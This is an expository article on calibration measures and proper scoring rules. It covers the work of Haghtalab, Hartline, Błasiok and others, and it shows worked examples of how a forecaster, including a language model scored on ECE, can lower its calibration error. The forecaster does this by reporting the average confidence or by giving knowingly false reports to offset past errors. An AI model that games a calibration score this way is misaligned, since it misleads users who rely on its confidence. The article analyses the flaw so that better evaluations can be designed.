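# Can a forecaster lower its calibration error by misreporting its beliefs?

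## Calibration, proper scoring rules and what counts as gaming a score

A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens on 70% of the occasions when it says 70%, and likewise for every other probability it reports. Meteorologists and statisticians have studied calibration since the 1950s because listeners need to know whether they can take forecasts at face value. Doctors now also want calibrated estimates of disease risk, and engineers want calibrated probabilities from neural networks. Real records rarely match their forecasts perfectly, so comparing forecasters requires a calibration measure, which is a number computed from the reports and outcomes that shows how far off each record is.

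Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rain is exactly 70% on each of the next 100 days, independently, and its pay rises as its calibration error falls. If it honestly reports 70% every day, the number of wet days will still differ from 70 by about 3.6 on average, by chance alone, and a calibration measure counts that difference as error. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability expects to be well calibrated in the long run, but that result does not rule out chance error over 100 days. If some other series of reports would reduce the error, the pay scheme gives the forecaster a reason to misreport its beliefs.

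### Three measures of calibration error

Let T be the number of forecasts, rₜ the report on occasion t, and yₜ the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For each value v that the forecaster reports, bias(v) is the sum of yₜ − v over the occasions when rₜ = v. This is the number of events that happened on those occasions minus the number expected from the reports. A record is perfectly calibrated if bias(v) is zero for every v.

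The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which adds up the biases without regard to sign:

ECE = Σᵥ |bias(v)|

Say a forecaster announces 70% on ten days, six of them wet, and 20% on ten other days, three of them wet. The biases are 6 − 7 = −1 and 3 − 2 = +1, so the ECE is 2. This is a total over the sequence, as in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024). *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the gaps between each report and the observed frequency, weighting each gap by the share of forecasts with that report. This equals the total divided by the number of forecasts, T, which here is 2/20 = 0.1. Totals are common in work on sequences of forecasts, and averages in work on fixed batches. Figures in the rest of this discussion of the three measures are totals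 unless marked as per forecast.

A tiny change in forecasts can cause a large change in ECE, a defect that has nothing to do with dishonesty. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two equally common cases, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A forecaster who says 1/2 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead says slightly less than 1/2 for the first and slightly more for the second, ECE scores the two cases separately, and the error per forecast jumps from 0 to almost 1/2. Neural networks tend to give a slightly different number for every input, so ECE can greatly overstate how far they are from calibrated.

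The usual remedy is binning, in which the analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and pools the biases within each interval before taking absolute values. The measured error then depends on where the intervals begin and end. In the two-case example, an odd number of equal bins puts both reports in the middle bin and gives an error of 0, while an even number puts a boundary at 1/2 and again gives an error of almost 1/2. Błasiok and colleagues also point to studies of real models in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated. Pooling can also hide real miscalibration. A single bin over the twenty days above would give an error of zero, because the surplus of rain on the 20% days cancels the shortfall on the 70% days.

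Smooth calibration error replaces the hard edges of bins with a gradual weighting:

smCE = the largest value of Σₜ f(rₜ)(yₜ − rₜ)

The maximum is over all functions f that take values between −1 and 1 and are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that f(u) and f(v) differ by at most |u − v|. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) gives the intuition. If forecasts near some value u are too low on the whole, a function with a small bump around u picks up the bias, and the error is large. But reports very close together must get nearly equal weights, so an overestimate at 0.501 can offset an underestimate at 0.499. Without the Lipschitz condition, f could be +1 wherever the bias is positive and −1 wherever it is negative, and the formula would reduce to ECE. For the twenty rainy and dry days, f(0.2) and f(0.7) can differ by at most 0.5, so the smooth error is 0.5, whereas the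 ECE was 2.

Distance from calibration, which Błasiok and colleagues proposed as the ground truth for the other measures, is the smallest total change to the reports that would make them perfectly calibrated:

distance = the smallest value of Σₜ |rₜ − zₜ|

Here z ranges over all lists of reports that would have been perfectly calibrated for the outcomes that occurred. Three ten-day records show how the measures differ.

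| Record of ten days | ECE | Smooth calibration error | Distance from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.5 every day; five days are wet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says 0.49 on five dry days and 0.51 on five wet days | 4.9 | 0.049 | 0.1 |
| Says 0.5 every day; all ten days are wet | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The second record's ECE is nearly as high as the third's. But changing each report in the second record by 0.01 makes it perfectly calibrated, so its distance is only 0.1. The third record needs a change of 0.5 on every day.

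The distance is continuous by construction. As *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains, changing the reports by ε on average changes the distance per forecast by at most ε. But the distance is awkward to compute, and when forecasts depend on features of each case, it depends on those features too, which the evaluator may not have. Smooth calibration error can be computed from reports and outcomes alone. Per forecast, the distance is at least half the smooth calibration error and at most a constant times its square root. The upper bound is loose, but according to *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026), it is essentially the best possible using only reports and outcomes.

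Continuity removes the jump, but it doesn't guarantee that honest reporting gives the lowest error. Haghtalab and colleagues found that both continuous measures sometimes give a lower error to a forecaster that misreports its beliefs.

### Proper scoring rules

An older way of grading forecasts is to use a scoring rule, which assigns a loss to each individual report and its outcome. The rule is proper if reporting the forecaster's true belief minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) states the definition with rewards instead of losses and gives two standard examples. The Brier score, a quadratic rule proposed by Glenn Brier in 1950, is the squared difference (r − y)² between the report r and the outcome y. The logarithmic rule assigns a loss of −log r if the event happens and −log(1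 − r) if it does not.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r expects a loss of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The reported probability r does not affect the first term of the last expression, and the second term is zero only when r = p. If the chance of rain is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%. For the logarithmic rule, setting the derivative −p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r) to zero also gives r = p.

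Some sensible-looking losses lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference |r − y|, the expected loss at a 70% chance of rain would be 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls as r rises. The forecaster would therefore minimize its expected loss by reporting a 100% chance of rain.

### What the Brier score contains besides calibration

The Brier score is related to calibration through an identity that statisticians worked out from the 1960s on. Group the forecasts by report, and let n(v) be the number of times the forecaster said v and f(v) the frequency of the event on those occasions. Then

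average Brier score = (1/T) Σᵥ n(v)(v − f(v))² + (1/T) Σᵥ n(v) f(v)(1 − f(v))

The first sum is the calibration part, which is like ECE but squares the differences. The second, the refinement part, is small when the forecaster has sorted the occasions into groups in which the event nearly always or nearly never happens. Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) uses three terms because it splits refinement into uncertainty minus resolution. The uncertainty in the events themselves is m(1 − m), where m is the event's overall frequency. The resolution is (1/T) Σᵥ n(v)(f(v) − m)², which grows as the event's frequency varies more across groups.

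In the twenty-day record, with its reports of 70% and 20%, the average Brier score is 0.235, the sum of a calibration part of 0.01 and a refinement part of 0.225. The refinement part is the uncertainty, 0.2475 (it rained on nine days of twenty), minus the resolution, 0.0225. A second forecaster who said 45% every day would have a calibration part and an ECE of exactly zero, but its Brier score would be 0.2475, and its reports would give no information about which days were more likely to be wet. The second forecaster therefore does better than the first on calibration error but worse on Brier score.

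DeGroot and Fienberg call the forecaster who always announces the overall frequency well calibrated "but clearly useless". They also prove that the overall score under any proper rule, not just the squared-error rule, separates into a calibration part and a refinement part, and that under a strictly proper rule the calibration part reaches its best value only for a calibrated forecaster. For the logarithmic rule, the refinement part is the average entropy of the observed frequencies. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) includes the result in a general treatment of proper scores and of what it means for one forecaster to be better informed than another.

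DeGroot and Fienberg also argue that anyone who has the record can remove the calibration part by replacing each report with the frequency observed when it was given. Here, 70% becomes 60% and 20% becomes 30%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.235 to 0.225 and leaves the refinement part unchanged. Such relabelling can't improve how the days are sorted into groups, because that takes knowledge about the weather. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score, since a forecaster can always make its calibration score arbitrarily small, even without any knowledge.

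Calibration needs its own measure because the Brier score does not show whether forecasts are calibrated. A forecaster who honestly says 50% for every toss of a fair coin scores 0.25 each time. A forecaster who says 50% on days that all turn out wet also scores 0.25 each time, even though the first is calibrated and the second is off by 50 percentage points.

Grading forecasters on the calibration part of the decomposition alone is not enough either, because the proof of properness above applies to the whole score. Without the refinement part, the forecaster who always says 45% gets a perfect grade, and a better-informed colleague has a reason to copy that forecast.

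### Truthful, complete and sound measures

Haghtalab and colleagues made these requirements precise. In their sequential setting, the forecaster knows the probability distribution from which a sequence of T binary outcomes is drawn. The forecaster reports a probability for each outcome, then sees that outcome before making the next report, which can therefore depend on everything that has happened so far.

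Their truthful forecaster always reports the probability of the next event given the outcomes so far. A strategic forecaster has the same knowledge and picks whatever reports make the expected error smallest; write OPT for that smallest value. A measure is (α, β)-truthful if, for every distribution of outcomes,

expected error of the truthful forecaster ≤ α · OPT + β

A (1, 0)-truthful measure is exactly truthful, meaning that no strategy gives a lower expected error than honest forecasting. Larger values of α or β allow a forecaster to gain by misreporting, but only by a limited amount. A truthfulness gap shows that a measure fails badly. It is a distribution on which the strategic forecaster's error is small and the truthful forecaster's is large. For instance, a gap of "0 to √T" means that a strategic forecaster can reduce the expected error to zero, while a truthful forecaster's total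 error grows like the square root of T, the number of forecasts.

Assuming that the forecaster knows the true distribution is less restrictive than it may look, because we can also treat that distribution as the forecaster's own belief, right or wrong. The question is then whether the forecaster, given that belief, expects to gain from misreporting. Forecasting against an adversary who picks the outcomes is a different problem, in which there is no true belief to report.

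Truthfulness alone is cheap. A measure that equals zero for every record is exactly truthful and worthless. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore add two minimum conditions, both for totals over T:

- A complete measure is zero when the reports are all 0 or 1 and all correct. On independent events that each have probability a, a forecaster who always says a must have an expected total that grows more slowly than T, so that the error per forecast vanishes.
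- For a sound measure the total must grow in proportion to T when the reports are all 0 or 1 and all wrong, and also when the events have probability a and the forecaster always says some other number b.

When an honest forecaster predicts tosses of a fair coin, its ECE is about 4 after 100 tosses and about 40 after 10,000, so the error per forecast falls from 0.04 to 0.004. Its total Brier loss after T tosses is T/4, a fixed fraction of the worst possible loss T, so the Brier score is not complete, although it is exactly truthful and sound. Haghtalab and colleagues show that every proper scoring rule, apart from trivial ones, fails completeness in the same way. ECE meets the two minimum conditions, completeness and soundness, but is not truthful.

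*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) studies the simpler batch setting, in which the outcomes are independent and the forecaster makes all T reports before seeing any of them. The forecaster therefore cannot adjust later reports in response to earlier outcomes. The paper calls a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes expected error, whatever those probabilities are. Hartline and colleagues construct an exactly truthful measure for batches that is also complete and sound, whereas Gokul and colleagues prove that no such measure exists for sequences.

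The batch literature also defines "complete" and "sound" more strictly. Haghtalab and colleagues apply their conditions mainly to forecasters who repeat one number. Hartline and colleagues require the average error to vanish for every calibrated way of producing reports, and not to vanish for any miscalibrated one. They point out that the looser conditions would be satisfied by a measure that checks only whether the average report matches the average outcome and whether reports of 0 and 1 are ever wrong. If half the days were wet, that measure would assign zero error to a forecaster who gave an 80% chance of rain before every dry day and 20% before every wet one.

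Exact ECE is complete under the looser definition but not under the stricter one. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and the forecaster reports them honestly, almost no two reports are the same. Each report then forms its own group, whose observed frequency is 0 or 1, so the error per forecast is at least 1/3 no matter how large the batch is. Smooth calibration error and distance from calibration are complete under both definitions.

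### Lying about a belief and withholding information

By these definitions, any report other than the forecaster's full belief is untruthful, but untruthful reports affect listeners differently. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 20% on half of all mornings and 80% on the rest. If it says 50% every morning, it withholds information, but the number is still correct for someone who knows only that it is morning, and a person who bets at those odds will break even over time. If it says 55% every morning, it misstates even the average of its beliefs, and anyone who bets on rain at those odds will lose money over time.

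DeGroot and Fienberg's notion of refinement describes withholding exactly. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if a listener could produce the second's forecasts by merging or randomising the first's in a way that keeps them calibrated. For example, a listener can merge the 20% and 80% forecasts into a constant 50%, but can't recover them from the 50% without knowing something about the weather.

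Other cases are harder to classify. In the sequential setting, a forecaster might report a 50% chance of rain on a day it knows will be dry, because too many of its earlier 50% days were wet. Rain may then follow its 50% reports exactly half the time, so the pooled record shows no miscalibration, but that day's forecast still misleads anyone who uses it to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

Under a strictly proper rule, both kinds of departure from honest reporting worsen the forecaster's expected score. In the example with beliefs of 20% and 80%, the honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.16 per day. Saying 50% every day raises it to 0.25, and saying 55% raises it to 0.2525. Nearly all of the increase comes from withholding information, which a perfect calibration record can conceal.

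## Reporting the average instead of one's beliefs

The simplest way for a forecaster to lower its calibration error without knowing more is to withhold information by reporting the average of its beliefs as every forecast. The cases below are all in the batch setting, and errors are averages per forecast.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster has to state its confidence in each of 100 answers. It knows that each of the first 50 has a 0.6 chance of being right and each of the other 50 has a 0.8 chance, all independently. A truthful forecaster reports 0.6 for the first 50 and 0.8 for the rest, but a strategic one can report 0.7 for all 100.

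The truthful forecaster's ECE depends on two counts. The number of right answers in the first group has mean 30 and variance 50 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12, so its standard deviation is 3.46. In the second group the mean is 40, the variance is 8 and the standard deviation is 2.83. A normally distributed count with standard deviation σ misses its mean by σ√(2/π), or about 0.798σ, on average. ECE adds the two misses without regard to sign, so

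expected ECE of the truthful forecaster ≈ 0.798 × (3.46 + 2.83) / 100 ≈ 0.050

For the forecaster who always says 0.7, only the total number of right answers matters. Its mean is 70 and its variance is 12 + 8 = 20, which gives a standard deviation of 4.47 and

expected ECE of the constant forecaster ≈ 0.798 × 4.47 / 100 ≈ 0.036

Reporting the average can lower ECE because biases in opposite directions cancel. If 33 answers in the first group and 38 in the second turn out right, the truthful forecaster has biases of +3 and −2 and an ECE of 0.05, while the constant forecaster has a bias of +1 and an ECE of 0.01. When both biases have the same sign, nothing cancels and the two forecasters have the same ECE, so the constant forecaster never does worse.

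The Brier score ranks the two forecasters in the opposite order. The truthful forecaster's expected score is (0.24 + 0.16)/2 = 0.20. The constant forecast is 0.1 away from the true chance on every question, which adds 0.1² = 0.01, for an expected score of 0.21.

When a forecaster has only two distinct beliefs, reporting their average lowers ECE by less as the sample grows. At 10,000 questions, the expected ECE is about 0.0050 for the truthful forecaster and 0.0036 for the one who reports the average, while the truthful forecaster's Brier score is still better by 0.01. In a large sample, the constant report must also be closer to the true average to have the lower ECE. A forecaster who always reports 0.72 is miscalibrated, but on 100 questions its expected ECE is about 0.039, still lower than the truthful forecaster's. On 10,000 questions its ECE is about 0.02, four times the truthful forecaster's.

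### When every belief is different

Larger samples do not reduce a truthful forecaster's measured error if it hardly ever repeats a number. In the earlier example from Hartline and colleagues, where the true chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, the truthful forecaster's unbinned ECE averages about 0.48 and never falls below 1/3. If a forecaster says 0.5 every time, all its forecasts are in one group, and its only error comes from chance variation in the outcomes. That error averages about 0.4/√T for T forecasts, which is 0.04 for 100 forecasts and 0.004 for 10,000.

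Always reporting a constant slightly off 0.5 also gives a lower ECE than reporting truthfully, and in a large batch the constant can be well away from 0.5. Someone who says 80% every time, about events that happen half the time, has an ECE of about 0.3, which is below the truthful forecaster's minimum. Truthful reporting has the best expected Brier score, at 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the constant 0.5 and 0.34 for the constant 0.8.

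### Why averaging never raises the error

Hartline and colleagues proved a general theorem behind these examples. Replacing every report with the mean report r̄ never increases ECE (binned or not), smooth calibration error or distance from calibration. This holds for any list of reports and any list of outcomes, not just on average, so the forecaster takes no risk by averaging.

The proof compares both lists of reports with one number, |r̄ − ȳ|, where ȳ is the fraction of events that happened. The constant forecaster's error equals that number on all these measures. No other list with the same mean can have a smaller error, for a slightly different reason in each case:

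- For ECE, the absolute biases add up to at least the absolute value of their sum, which is |r̄ − ȳ| per forecast. The same argument works for the biases of bins.
- For smooth calibration error, the permitted weighting functions include the constants +1 and −1, and the better of these already gives |r̄ − ȳ|.
- For distance from calibration, any perfectly calibrated list of reports has mean ȳ. Turning the original reports into such a list therefore means moving them by at least |r̄ − ȳ| on average.

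Reporting the average of one's beliefs does not correct an average that is too high or too low. If a forecaster's reports average 0.9 but only 70% of its answers are right, its calibration error is still at least 0.2.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the measure. For two events with chances of 25% and 75%, Hartline and colleagues calculate an expected smooth calibration error of 0.234 for the truthful forecaster and 0.188 for one who says 50% twice. In the example with 100 questions, the smooth calibration errors are nearly equal, at about 0.037 and 0.036. The weighting function must give 0.6 and 0.8 nearly the same weight, so most of the cancellation between their errors happens even when the forecaster reports them separately. For batches, misreporting can lower smooth calibration error only by a bounded factor. Unbinned ECE has no such bound, because the error from reporting a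 constant goes to zero while the truthful forecaster's error stays above 1/3.

### What binning changes

Binning groups enough truthful forecasts together for chance errors to average out, but a forecaster can still lower its expected error by always reporting the average. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, compare the two strategies with m bins and n forecasts. Truthful reporting puts about n/m forecasts in each bin and gives an error of order √(m/n), whereas always reporting the average puts all n forecasts in one bin and gives an error of order 1/√n. If the truthful reports are spread evenly over ten bins on a test of 1,000 questions, and the outcomes are as variable as in the worked example, the expected error is about 0.036 for truthful reporting and 0.011 for reporting the average.

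Using fewer bins narrows the gap, and with a single bin it disappears, but wide bins can hide real miscalibration. Squaring the gaps instead of taking absolute values does not help either. In the worked example, the squared version of ECE comes to 0.004 for the truthful forecaster and 0.002 for the constant. For any fixed grouping of the questions, truthful reports would minimize the expected squared error. But the forecaster's own reports determine the grouping, and because the formula divides by the size of each group, several small groups contribute more chance error than one large group. (Hartline and colleagues remove the incentive with a batch score that drops this division.)

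This may help explain why changing the number of bins can reverse a ranking of models. Lu and colleagues trained versions of a small image classifier on different subsets of the data and compared their calibration errors with their predictive quality. The usual binned error showed opposite trends with 5 bins and with 2,000, while errors designed to be truthful kept the same trend. The experiment covered only one architecture and one dataset, but the direction of the result fits the theory that spreading out a classifier's confidences adds more chance error when there are more bins.

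### Evaluations of language models

A language model's confidence in an answer can come from the probabilities it assigns to words, from its own statement, or from a separate program that estimates whether the answer is right. In each case, anyone can replace all the confidences with the model's overall accuracy. The ECE is then exactly zero if that accuracy was measured on the test questions themselves, and close to zero if it was measured on earlier questions of the same kind.

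Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, tested a constant forecast on a dataset in which models must write calls to software tools. Always predicting the accuracy on the training questions gave a smoothed version of ECE of 0.001, averaged over six models. An estimator that used the models' internal activations had a higher error, 0.05, although it was considerably better at identifying which answers to trust.

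Ordinary recalibration improved on the raw confidences but was no more useful than the constant. One standard method replaces each raw confidence with the accuracy of the training answers that had similar confidence. It cut the smoothed error from 0.22 to 0.02 and raised the utility score described below from 0.53 to 0.78, the same score the constant achieved. The recalibrated confidences had clustered around the base rate.

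Some published comparisons make this problem hard to notice. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses ECE as its main measure of confidence. On a set of scientific claims, its method lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's ECE from 23.5 to 12.9 percentage points compared with asking the model how confident it was. But reporting the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every claim would have given an ECE near zero, so the drop can't show that the new confidences separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The system needs that separation because it uses the confidences to decide when to search for evidence. There is better evidence in the finished fact-checker's accuracy, which was higher than a rival system's, and in a measure of separation reported in the paper's appendix.

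Temperature scaling lowers ECE in a related way. It divides a model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, by a constant called the temperature (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026, *JUCAL*). A temperature above 1 moves all the probabilities towards an even split. With two possible answers and a temperature of 5, confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 become 0.71, 0.61 and 0.52. Their order is unchanged, so they are no better than before at indicating which answers are likely to be wrong.

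Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, found this pattern when they tested confidence methods on question-answering datasets. They measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are averages over five datasets for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

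| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model states it in words | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Thermometer, a temperature-scaling method | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| EliCal, trained on the model's agreement with itself and 1,000 marked questions | 0.05 | 0.84 |

The second and third methods have almost the same ECE, but only the third separates right answers from wrong ones well. Ni and colleagues report that the temperature-scaling methods mostly chose temperatures between 5 and 10, which lowered confidence on every question until the average came close to the model's accuracy. The first two rows start from different signals, so temperature scaling did not necessarily cause the lower AUROC in the second. Temperature scaling is a legitimate correction when a model is overconfident throughout, because lowering its confidences brings them closer to the truth and improves the Brier score too.

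### What other scores catch

The worked example shows what AUROC and other metrics reported alongside ECE can detect. The table adds a third forecaster, who can tell the two groups of questions apart but is overconfident, reporting 0.90 and 0.99 instead of 0.6 and 0.8.

| Reports on the 100 questions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Utility at a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 (truthful) | 0.050 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
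| 0.7 throughout | 0.036 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.245 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

AUROC detects the constant report but not the overconfidence, because it depends only on the order of the reports. The Brier score penalizes both faults, but a single Brier score does not show which one a forecaster has.

The last column is a metric that Subramani and colleagues call EURO, for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle". A user trusts an answer if the confidence exceeds a threshold u, and the threshold reflects the stakes: at 0.75, rejecting a wrong answer is worth three times as much as using a right one. The score is

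EURO(u) = [(1 − u) × right answers trusted + u × wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − u) × all right answers + u × all wrong answers]

The truthful forecaster's user trusts only the second group, and can expect to use 40 right answers and reject 20 wrong ones. That gives (10 + 15)/(17.5 + 22.5), or 0.63. The user rejects every answer when given the constant forecast, and trusts every answer when given the overconfident one. A fault in the forecasts affects EURO only if it changes a decision. At a threshold of 0.5, users of all three forecasters would trust every answer, so the scores would be equal.

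Subramani and colleagues therefore also average EURO over all thresholds, which produced the utility scores of 0.78 above. They argue for EURO on the grounds that ECE, AUROC and the Brier score all ignore how serious mistakes are in a particular task. The averaged version gives up much of that advantage. For a model that is right half the time, it equals one minus the Brier score. Always reporting the base rate then scores 0.75, so a respectable-looking score may reflect no information, and readers can't tell without that baseline for comparison.

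Heiss and colleagues report the logarithmic score, AUROC, and how many answers a set must contain to include the correct one at a chosen rate. Vague forecasts need larger sets. Their method works on groups of models and adds a second constant that stretches or shrinks the disagreement between them. This can change the order of the confidences, which a single temperature cannot do. The method reduced the logarithmic score by up to 15% and the set size by up to 20% compared with earlier methods.

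### Is the low error simply correct?

One can reply that a forecaster who says 0.7 about answers that are right 70% of the time is calibrated, so a calibration measure should give it a low error. A separate score should measure whether the forecast is informative.

This is a good answer to the part of the criticism that mistakenly treats calibration error as an overall grade. Subramani and colleagues object that, for a model that is right half the time, ECE is 0 for an estimator that always gives 0.5 but 0.25 for one that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. The second estimator is far more useful, but it is also badly miscalibrated, because the answers it rates at 0.75 are always right. Hartline and colleagues use the same pattern of reports as an example of what a sound measure must penalize.

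But the reply does not explain why the truthful forecaster should score worse. In the worked example, the truthful and constant forecasters are equally calibrated, so a measure of calibration alone should score them equally. The difference between their scores, 0.050 and 0.036, is chance error. The reply fails completely for the forecaster who says 80% about events that happen half the time. That forecaster is miscalibrated by any definition, yet its unbinned ECE is lower than the truthful forecaster's.

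The distortion is small on a test with thousands of questions and a handful of distinct confidences, so the reply nearly holds there. When a few hundred questions are spread over many bins, chance error can outweigh real differences in calibration. Reporting AUROC or the Brier score next to ECE lets a reader spot a forecaster that gives the same confidence on every question, but the incentive to misreport remains if ECE alone decides which system wins or if ECE is the training reward.

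## Using known outcomes to offset past errors

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next report can choose later reports to cancel the chance errors in earlier ones. Haghtalab and colleagues give a short example where this reduces the calibration error to zero. Errors here are totals over the sequence unless marked as per forecast.

### A coin, a certain 0 and a certain 1

The outcomes come in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin toss, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. The second is always 0 and the third is always 1. The forecaster knows this, so its truthful forecasts are 1/2, 0 and 1 in every block.

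The strategic forecaster also says 1/2 on the coin. Heads leaves a bias of +1/2 on the report 1/2, and tails leaves a bias of −1/2. What it does next depends on the toss:

- After heads, it says 1/2 on the certain 0. This adds −1/2 and brings the bias back to zero. It then says 1 on the certain 1.
- After tails, it says 0 on the certain 0. It then says 1/2 on the certain 1, which adds +1/2 and again brings the bias back to zero.

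Either way, the block contains two reports of 1/2, and the event happens on exactly one of those occasions. These are the results for 100 blocks, or 300 forecasts:

| | Truthful forecaster | Strategic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of 1/2 | 100 | 200 |
| Events on those occasions | 50, give or take about 4 | exactly 100 |
| Expected ECE | about 4 | 0 |
| Total Brier loss | 25 | 50 |

To get its perfect calibration record, the strategic forecaster has to report 50% for 100 outcomes that it knows for certain. Each of these false reports adds 0.25 to its Brier loss, while a truthful report would add nothing. The truthful forecaster's Brier loss is 25, and chance error contributes only 0.25 of that on average, through the calibration part of the decomposition. The strategic forecaster removes that 0.25 but adds 25.25 to the refinement part.

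Smooth calibration error and distance from calibration give the same totals as ECE, about 4 for truthful reporting and 0 for misreporting. The truthful forecaster's only bias is at 1/2, so there are no other biases for smoothing to combine it with. In a batch, misreporting can lower smooth calibration error only by a bounded factor, but here it removes the error.

The forecaster needs feedback to offset past errors. If it had to submit all 300 reports in advance, no choice of numbers would bring its expected ECE below about 4. ECE is at least the difference between the number of events and the sum of the reports, and the coins make the number of events vary whatever the reports are. Averaging, which helped in batches, does not lower ECE here. A forecaster who reports 1/2 on all 300 occasions has exactly the same ECE as the truthful forecaster, and a Brier loss of 75.

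### Would anyone notice?

The false reports are easy to see when the forecasts are separated by their position in the block. The strategic forecaster says 1/2 about 50 times on the second outcome, and the event never happens in those cases; it also says 1/2 about 50 times on the third, and the event always happens in those. Pooling the two groups hides both errors because the event happens in about half of the combined cases.

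Dawid proved that coherent forecasters expect to be well calibrated in the long run. His theorem also applies to selections like these, as long as the decision to include a day depends only on information available before that day's outcome. Dawid mentions forecasters who "cheat" by quoting probabilities they do not believe in order to look better calibrated, an idea from a 1979 comment by DeGroot. Dawid thought this might work to a limited extent, but would not guarantee that the forecasts matched the frequencies on other selections of days. In the coin example, cheating gives perfect calibration on the pooled record but very poor calibration on the second outcomes alone.

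An evaluator could therefore check subsets of the record as well as the whole. But the evaluator should choose the subsets before seeing the outcomes, because anyone who searches through enough subsets of an honest record will find some that look miscalibrated by chance.

### Covering up and sidestepping

The three-step example adapts one from *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020). In the original, all the coin flips come first, followed by a run of certain 1s and an equally long run of certain 0s. The forecaster predicts 1/2 on every flip. If there were too few heads, it keeps predicting 1/2 during the certain 1s until the bias is gone. If there were too many, it does the same during the certain 0s. Otherwise it tells the truth. Qiao and Valiant call this a "cover-up".

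Covering up takes far fewer false reports in this arrangement, because most of the coins' errors cancel by themselves. After 100 coins the bias is about 4 in size, and each false report removes 1/2, so about 8 false reports are enough on average. They raise the total Brier loss only from 25 to about 27. Adding the Brier loss to the ECE would not deter this forecaster, since its combined total is about 27, compared with about 29 for the truthful forecaster.

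Qiao and Valiant studied how much calibration error an adversary who picks the outcomes can force on any forecaster. The adversary might divide the sequence into many stretches, each with its own probability, so that an honest forecaster picks up new chance error in every stretch. But a dishonest forecaster can use later stretches to cancel errors from earlier ones, which made it harder to prove a bound that holds for every forecaster.

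The adversary counters this by sidestepping. Suppose 54 of the first 100 tosses are heads and the forecaster said 1/2 each time, giving a bias of +4. The adversary then switches to a coin that lands heads 3/4 of the time. Each further report of 1/2 now adds 1/4 to the bias on average, so repeating the old forecast makes the error worse. If there had been too few heads, the adversary would have switched to a coin with a 1/4 chance of heads. After using the 3/4 coin for a while, it switches again, to 7/8 or 5/8, depending on the sign of the new bias.

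The simple version of this works for only a limited number of switches, proportional to log T, because each switch halves the range of probabilities left until they are too close together to matter. The full proof prevents the forecaster from offsetting its errors in a substantial fraction of the stretches, though not all of them. This is enough to force a total ECE of order T^0.528 on every forecaster, slightly more than the √T that comes from tossing a fair coin throughout.

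Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, develop a general forecasting method that offsets past errors. The forecaster chooses each report so that the new error will tend to run in the opposite direction to the past ones, which they call "backcasting". The method doesn't require knowing any outcome in advance, and it offsets errors on average rather than exactly. It is also harder to call dishonest, because its forecaster has no beliefs about the weather to misreport.

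### Which measures have this flaw

Haghtalab and colleagues used the block example and variations on it to examine the main calibration measures. In this table, "complete" and "sound" have their looser meanings, which mostly concern forecasters who repeat a single number. The gap is between the strategic forecaster's error and the truthful forecaster's on the worst example the researchers found.

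| Measure | Complete? | Sound? | Truthfulness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Yes | Yes | 0 to order T |
| Maximum swap regret | Yes | Yes | 0 to order T |
| Smooth calibration error | Yes | Yes | 0 to order √T |
| Distance from calibration | Yes | Yes | 0 to order √T |
| Interval calibration error | Yes | Yes | 0 to order √T |
| Laplace-kernel calibration error | Yes | Yes | 0 to order √T |
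| U-calibration error | Yes | Yes | constant to order √T |
| Proper scoring rules | No | Yes | none: exactly truthful |
| Smooth calibration error plus √T | No | Yes | truthful up to a constant factor |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | Yes | Yes | truthful up to a constant factor |

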